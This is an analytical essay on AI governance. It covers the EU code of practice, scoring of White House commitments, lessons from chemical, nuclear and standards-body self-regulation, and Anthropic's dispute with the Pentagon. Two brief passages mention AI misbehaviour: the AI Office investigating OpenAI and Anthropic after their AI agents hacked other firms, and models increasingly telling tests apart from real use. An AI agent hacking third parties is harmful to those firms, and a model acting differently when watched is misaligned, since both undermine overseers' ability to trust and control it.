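The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by the AI Act, whose duties have applied to developers since 2 August 2025 whether or not they sign the code. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

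The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, slightly fewer than Bengio and colleagues counted in December 2025. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

Meta announced its refusal to sign on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported the same day that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had written, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Kaplan said the code left developers unsure of their legal position, went beyond the Act's requirements, and could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

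The Commission, by contrast, says that signing the code gives companies more legal certainty, and both sides have a point. A signatory knows what the regulator will accept as proof of compliance. But if the code goes further than the Act, the signatory also takes on work the law doesn't require, and Meta may have preferred an uncertain duty to a certain, larger one. Companies that signed had similar concerns. Mistral had recently asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, and Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

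xAI took a middle course on 31 July, two days before the duties began. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes its statement that "xAI supports AI safety". The company went on to call the rest of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach. This is more informative than a full signature would have been, and few joint positions allow it.

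xAI was also under fire from its peers that month. It had released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation that other labs customarily publish, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it by name. In August it published that documentation, along with the final version of a safety framework it had promised for May. This is probably the best example in AI of pressure pushing a laggard towards more restraint. Even so, the EU deadline fell in the same few weeks, and xAI might have finished the work then without any criticism.

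Meta's refusal did not lead to a wave of refusals. OpenAI and Mistral had already said they would sign, and Anthropic, Google and xAI announced their decisions after Meta's. In the ten-firm example of a signing cascade, what a firm loses by staying silent depends on how many firms have signed. Here a regulator determined much of that loss, so one prominent refusal did little to make the next one easier.

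Like Meta, the frontier labs Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are missing from the Commission's list, although Z.ai had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu. The coverage was about Meta, presumably because its American rivals had signed. Meta also had sympathy at home. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A year later, Anthropic refused to sign a letter that Washington's technology advisers liked, and had no such support.

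### What refusing has cost

By staying outside the code, Meta gave up a good deal, at least on paper. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company outside the code must report its safety measures to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, and show how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code, so the company may have to study the code in detail anyway. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

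The larger threat is a fine. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue would be nearly $5 billion. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when setting fines, according to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a legal commentary. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to LexBlog.

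There is no public sign so far that refusing has harmed Meta. The Commission has not announced a fine against it or blocked one of its models. In October 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations to the AI Office now depend on whether it publishes the weights, since the Act excuses free and open models from some paperwork. Publishing them would probably help Meta less than this suggests, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

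The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not name these developers, but said that others had been spared because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The code offers its signatories roughly the same benefit, though she did not say that the spared companies had signed it.

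OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies publicly known to have been questioned, are both signatories. In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies after their AI agents hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. In November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Signing therefore did not shield them from questions about their conduct. The code would have been worthless as a safety measure if the regulator had left signatories alone after such incidents, but Meta's lawyers may also have noticed that the companies being questioned were ones that had signed.

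### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues made the first full attempt to check whether companies kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two examples are whether a company restricts model weights to staff who need access and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

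A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. They call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The full team then settled the disputed scores through discussion.

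The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with government, through agreements that gave a federal institute direct access to their models. Companies averaged 35 percent on red-teaming, though it was the first commitment on the list.

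The 16 companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Their average is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and introduction but 22.9 percent in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero on all three weight-security indicators in the introduction but full marks in the paper's detailed grid. With either score for Palantir, at least ten of the companies published nothing that earned a point.

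These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have strong security that it sensibly declines to describe. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies could reveal more without weakening their security, since each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company.

The scoring also automatically awarded the four points for labelling AI-made content to firms that make no audio or image models. Apple makes such models and received none of the four. It would have scored 27 percent, twice its actual score, if it had never built an image generator.

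### Why the early signatories did better

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45 percent. The later companies may have signed for show, wanting the praise the first group had received at the White House without intending to do much to earn it.

The scores look different when the first wave is split by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year.

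| Group | Scores (percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Forum members | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67 | 74 |
| July 2023, not a member | Inflection 37 | 37 |
| September 2023, none a member | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024, not a member | Apple 13 | 13 |

Inflection signed on the first day but scored below the average for the second wave. All the other early signatories were Forum members and none of the later ones were, so the early companies' lead is also a lead of Forum members over non-members. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments, and its members are mostly rich companies with large safety and policy staffs. The Forum's help, the members' wealth or their staffing could each explain the scores as well as sincerity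 could.

The companies did not freely choose when to sign, because the White House approached the leading developers first. It also wrote the commitments with those developers in mind, so Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business was not building frontier models, had less reason to publish evidence about protecting such models' weights. Wang and colleagues criticise the use of one text for such different firms. They think the commitments fitted the first wave's business practices better, but this does not show what motivated either group. The first wave's extra time probably explains little of the gap, because both waves had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring ended.

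The scores also cannot show whether signing made anyone safer. OpenAI might have scored 83 percent without signing. Testing this would require scores from before July 2023 or scores for similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues have neither.

### What newer tracking has found

Later checks suggest that disclosure has, if anything, worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers revised their questions and the set of companies changed between editions, so some of the drop may not reflect changes in behaviour. IBM, which was near the middle of Wang and colleagues' ranking, scored 95. xAI, which had declined the EU's transparency chapter, scored 14 and tied for last place.

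The AI Office met the same reticence. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Euractiv reports that many published only sketchy information or none. In August the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents such developers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. After a year of that approach, dozens of companies had evidently still not published the summary or not answered the Commission, even though the law already required the summary.

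*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and ranks the frontier labs' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. This is one analyst's judgement, but it is hard to name a weaker design, since the same companies write the commitments, carry them out and report on the results.

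### Responsible Care and the Climate Challenge

Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association introduced after the Bhopal disaster, is the most closely studied voluntary commitment of this kind. Members accepted codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to their neighbours. For its first decade or so the association required no outside inspection, and it did not publicly punish members that fell short.

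In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the norm for plants of the same size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

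That comparison leaves room for doubt, because the firms that joined may have done worse anyway. To address this, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much it pollutes. The study covers more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

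If membership itself reassured outsiders, as the share prices after accidents suggest, firms that had signed the promise to pollute less had less need to earn goodwill by installing new equipment. This could explain why the promise led to more pollution.

The same two economists found much more encouraging results for accidents than for emissions. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 participating plants, a fall of around two-thirds. The difference may be that an explosion is hard to hide and brings lawsuits and lost production on the firm that causes it, while emissions are gradual and few people know which firm they come from. If so, labs' promises should work best against failures that the public would notice and trace to one company, and worst for things like the security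 of model weights, where a lapse can go unseen for years.

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010), Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho compared early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge, a program under which American electricity companies agreed with the Department of Energy in the 1990s to limit their greenhouse gases. Their data cover more than 100 of the largest investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2000, including some that never joined. Participants as a whole did not cut emissions significantly more than non-participants, but early joiners cut theirs more than late joiners, whose cooperation the researchers call symbolic.

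The early joiners had also faced more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. Pressure was therefore associated with real effort in this case, and the companies that joined later got the same recognition for less effort. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured emissions and compared members with non-members, which makes their evidence about late joiners much stronger. Using that evidence to interpret the White House scores would be rash, though, because the late White House signatories, unlike the late-joining utilities, were not in the same business as the early ones.

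### The nuclear institute

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every company with a working nuclear plant joined. Their motive was much like that of the chemical firms. Another bad accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country, a shared risk reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

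Unlike the chemical association, the institute inspected plants. Every year or two, a team that included staff from other companies' plants spent about two weeks at a site watching the operators work. The institute graded each plant and kept its reports from the public, but it disclosed the grades at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive responsible for a badly run plant therefore faced peers who knew about it and whose own businesses it put at risk. Grades also affected what a company paid the industry's mutual insurer.

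The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The institute cannot take credit for all of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every company joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In that respect, the evidence is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care.

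Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure carried real force only after the government had shut the reactors, even though the institute had known about the problem first and understood it better. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote to the company's directors to condemn its management, and its top two executives soon left.

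In the White House and Seoul programmes, most of the pressure came before a company signed. Ministers and journalists could see which companies had signed, but afterwards they had little else to judge them by. Nuclear executives faced most of their pressure after joining, from people who had inspected their plants, and a poor result cost money. Responsible Care was more like the AI commitments, with little pressure after joining, at least until the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. Its members were as worried about their shared reputation as the nuclear companies were, so worry alone does not seem to be enough to keep up the pressure after companies join.

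The EU code has what Rees thought indispensable, a government with the power to force a shutdown, but it mostly lacks inspection. Its signatories have formed a task force under the AI Office to apply the code consistently, but members do not examine one another. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups and several supporters complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want officials who can verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results, and who will follow up bad answers to their questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

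Frontier labs would find it hard to copy the nuclear teams. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without being a competitor. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's security would learn how OpenAI protects its most valuable secret, so OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. Inspectors would more likely have to come from government or from independent evaluators. The AI Office has started to prepare for this. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell it whether a lab's description of its own precautions is true.

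## Technical standards bodies

In most industries, inspectors check companies against a technical standard, often drafted by engineers from the companies that will have to follow it. A lab that wants a stricter rule than its rivals do can argue for it on the drafting committee, but if it loses, the committee still publishes the standard as a consensus.

### What consensus means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) reproduces this definition from an ISO and IEC guide, with a note that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

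This definition excludes many objections. A company that objects once and then drops the matter has not sustained its opposition. A complaint about wording may not be substantial. A lone company may not be an important part of the concerned interests, and the committee's leaders usually decide whether it is. The procedures of ISO and IEC say that consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", but in practice a committee can treat an objection as resolved once it has discussed it and explained why it disagrees.

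### From proposal to publication

WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary* lists the stages an international standard passes through, from a new work item proposal to a final draft. A dissenting company has some opportunity to change the text at each stage, but changes become harder to make as the work goes on.

| Stage | What a dissenting company can do | How it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | Argue for a wider scope | Members approve a narrow one, which rules out its later comments |
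| Working draft | Supply text and defend it in meetings | The group prefers another text, or the company's expert misses the meeting |
| Committee draft | Send written comments through a national standards body | The group rejects them with reasons |
| Draft international standard | Persuade national bodies to vote no | Too few of them do |
| Final draft | Try to persuade them again | The time for technical changes has passed |

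Countries, not companies, vote at ISO. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 members vote, it takes eight to block a draft. To block one, a lab would first have to win over its own country's delegation, which its rivals also advise, and then seven others.

Companies often vote directly on American standards committees. *1.7 Consensus Vote*, from ANSI, which accredits these committees, says a negative vote must come with reasons and, if possible, wording that would resolve the objection. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* says that on the laser safety committee, unresolved objections go back to all the members, who can then change their votes. This gives a lone dissenter a second hearing, which the organisers of an open letter rarely offer. But the committee can still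 approve the standard over the objection, and appeals cover only procedure, so a company that loses a fair vote can't appeal on the grounds that it was right about the engineering.

Many dissenters give up before a vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told committee officers that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and that its formal right to give an opinion on a draft had "limited teeth". The workload is heavy. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, reports that in July 2026 the main European AI committee had 35 standards under development and the main international one had 48. A frontier lab can afford to send people to meetings, but it may be least able to spare the employees who best understand its safety work. If it sends someone else, or nobody, it may have little influence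 despite its money.

### Why voluntary standards matter

Companies can legally ignore most standards, but they may lose sales if they do. The US Supreme Court described how this works in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law with little or no change. Even where it wasn't law, testing laboratories normally would not certify products that did not meet it. Many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use products it left out.

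Under European law, if the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it receives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method, even a stricter one, has to prove its compliance itself, much like a company that has not signed the EU's code of practice.

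### Steel pipes and boiler valves

Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. In 1980, it wanted the electrical code to permit plastic conduit as well as steel. An expert panel of the association that publishes the code agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. Group leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and none of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group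 had not broken the rules, although it had circumvented them.

A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was immune because the law protects companies that lobby government, and governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. It held that a company with an economic interest in a standard has no such immunity when it exercises decision-making power in a private association of market participants, at least for harm the standard causes in the market without government adoption.

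The steel companies also had scientific reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury found that Allied acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe, but that belief did not excuse how it won the vote.

Six years earlier, the US Supreme Court had decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), which concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay and won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, in early 1971.

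John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee that interpreted this part of its boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. Hardin then wrote the society's reply. He called it "unofficial", so the full subcommittee did not have to see it, and a society employee signed it without checking its accuracy. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that the device failed the code.

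When Hydrolevel complained, the society's boiler committee replied in 1972 that the code was not meant to prohibit time delays. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold, for salvage value, everything except its lawsuit. The Supreme Court held the society liable because Hardin had appeared to speak with its authority, even if he acted only to help someone else's business. Three dissenting justices objected that the society received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer could now expose it to crippling damages.

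### What the rulings leave open

A company in the minority can sue when competitors rig a standards process, and since *Hydrolevel* it can also sue the standards body, which gives these bodies a strong reason to supervise their volunteers. But neither *Hydrolevel* nor the Indian Head ruling gives a company the right to have its proposal adopted, and both came too late to help the companies much in the market. Indian Head waited eight years for the final ruling, and Hydrolevel had gone out of business long before it won.

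The Supreme Court also left much undecided. In *Allied Tube* it declined to set general rules for antitrust liability in standard-setting, and the damages did not cover losses caused by governments adopting the code. In *Hydrolevel* it said it was not ruling on a good-faith interpretation that had reasonable support in health or safety.

These cases would help a safety-focused lab less than they helped Indian Head. If a committee rejects the lab's proposal for a stricter test, the lab can still run that test and sell its models, so it has no obvious lost profits to claim. The lab might even be the defendant if it filled a meeting with allies to pass a test that its rivals could not afford. Those rivals could cite *Allied Tube* against it, however sincerely it believed in the test. Agreements between labs outside standards bodies also raise antitrust questions, as a 2026 suit over an AI slowdown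 shows.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It is writing the standards that support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice currently covers the catastrophic risks that are the main focus of the labs' safety frameworks. The Act allows a European standard to take over that role later, which would give JTC 21 or a similar committee much more influence over frontier labs.

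National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. The European Commission, citing an internal questionnaire, told the European Ombudsman that more than half of these experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large technology companies dominate.

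It is hard to tell who is right because the committee's online platform shows which country appointed each expert but not who employs them, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's affiliations. A consultant whose client is a technology company could also count as independent. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, while the environmental group entitled to take part seems mostly to watch. Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers.

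In *Allied Tube*, a trial showed who had recruited the voters and who had paid for them. JTC 21's confidentiality rules would make similar behaviour harder for outsiders to notice, though there is no public evidence of any there. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

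### A dispute over speed

JTC 21 was running late by October 2025, so the technical boards above it asked the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation ended in a favourable vote. In that case, according to CEN and CENELEC (2025), the committee would address the consultation comments in the next version.

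A dissenter could therefore make a valid objection, lose the vote, and see companies adopt the published text before anyone acted on the objection. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the move unprecedented and reported strong opposition from the specialists involved. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), leaders of several of the projects asked the boards to restore the usual process, arguing that the change broke the organisations' own rules. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said the working groups would still see each draft before the consultation. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that JTC 21's chair had prepared a plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

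This dispute was between experts and their own institutions over procedure, and no lab played a visible part in it. A lab might have argued for a stricter clause in a working group and lost, but the confidentiality rules would probably have kept this from the public. The lack of public dissent therefore does not show that the labs agreed.

Consensus was easier to reach on the quality management draft. Its working group agreed unanimously on the text in October 2025, two days before the boards finished their meeting. A year later the text became the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

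The Commission had earlier considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would be enough, but decided that the standard's aims and understanding of risk differed too much from the Act's. Anthropic had announced in January 2025 that it was certified under that standard. A lab that meets an internationally agreed standard may therefore still have more to do to satisfy a regulator.

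### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, works on subjects much closer to the labs' own safety frameworks. In 2025 it published a series of non-binding technical reports on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, define risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors.

Member companies fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. It is not a formal standards body, and it does not put its reports to a public ballot or publish objections to them. As with a trade association's letters, readers can learn what the Forum recommends, but not which member wanted a lower threshold or how the others replied.

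The Forum's reports could acquire legal weight, as the labs' own safety frameworks have begun to do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." The Forum's reports are an obvious place to look for such practices. If regulators and courts look there, a view that six companies reached in private could become the standard of reasonable conduct for all six.

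### A floor or a norm

Most safety standards formally set only a minimum. If a standard calls for a week of adversarial testing, a lab that tests for a month also complies. The standards for the AI Act allow companies to take more precautions than they require.

Replacing a standard method is harder than adding to it. Hydrolevel's device differed from the dominant product, which let a competitor claim it broke the boiler code. Many in the industry still believed this two years after the committee accepted that devices with time delays could comply. A lab could face a similar problem with safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a lab might reasonably conclude that a standard test no longer reveals much. It would then have to run the old test as well as its own, or explain to every cautious buyer why it had dropped the one they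 recognised.

Certificates also hide extra effort, because a company that barely passes usually gets the same certificate as one that does far more. The stricter lab pays for precautions that many buyers can't see, so it may gradually lower its standards towards the minimum without anyone criticising it. It can publish its extra results, as Anthropic and others do, but few customers have the expertise to compare them.

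Few standards address catastrophic risk in detail, so for now they put little pressure of this sort on frontier labs. The Forum's reports seem more likely to make a strict lab look eccentric, because they describe what leading companies can agree on, and a lab that goes well beyond them departs from that consensus. Such a lab would do best to offer its own methods while the drafts of standards are still open, since committees often build on text that someone has already written and tried.

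## What standing apart has cost in contracts, customers and political favour

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of an AI company suffering consequences for a refusal, because it went to court and a judge could read both sides' emails. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the dispute's history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

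American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human involvement. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

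In autumn 2025 Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked it to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would not have met his objection.

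On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

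### What the rivals accepted

The Pentagon put "any lawful use" to each company separately, so it was not a joint position. But the companies that accepted it made Anthropic easier to punish, because the Pentagon needs Claude less when it can use other models. This resembles a signing cascade, except that here the customer penalized the company that held out.

xAI reportedly agreed to the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also reflected its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans a few days later, after heavy criticism. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work in late April.

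OpenAI and Anthropic therefore claimed nearly the same limits but disagreed over how to enforce them. OpenAI relied largely on existing law and its own technical safeguards, while Anthropic wanted a contractual ban that would hold even if the law allowed the use. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Outsiders can't tell how much protection either approach would have given, because most of the contract language is secret and neither company can easily monitor classified work.

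### Two laws and two rulings

President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin called this ban a secondary boycott. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

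Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. One law covers purchases for national security systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Lin in California. The other is a 2018 act on supply-chain security, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Lin suspends the president's order, the boycott and the first designation |
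| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges decline to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules that the government retaliated unlawfully |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The judges uphold the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

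The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that Anthropic could not be trusted, because the company had become hostile in the press and might tamper with a future model before delivering it.

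Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the private emails had stayed polite. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain designation until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, but Lin found that it had not shown this.

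The appeals court, however, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract does not pose the kind of risk the law was written for.

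The government's side has a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Joel Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A commander who isn't sure whether a contract permits a mission may hesitate. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin left it free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to make easier, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

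Which court is right matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to dissent. If Lin is right, Anthropic was blacklisted for speaking out, and could have refused quietly and lost only a contract. If the appeals majority is right, the refusal itself was enough. All three appeals judges, including Henderson, had already taken that view in April. Their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic not only for its limits on military use but also for its support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump.

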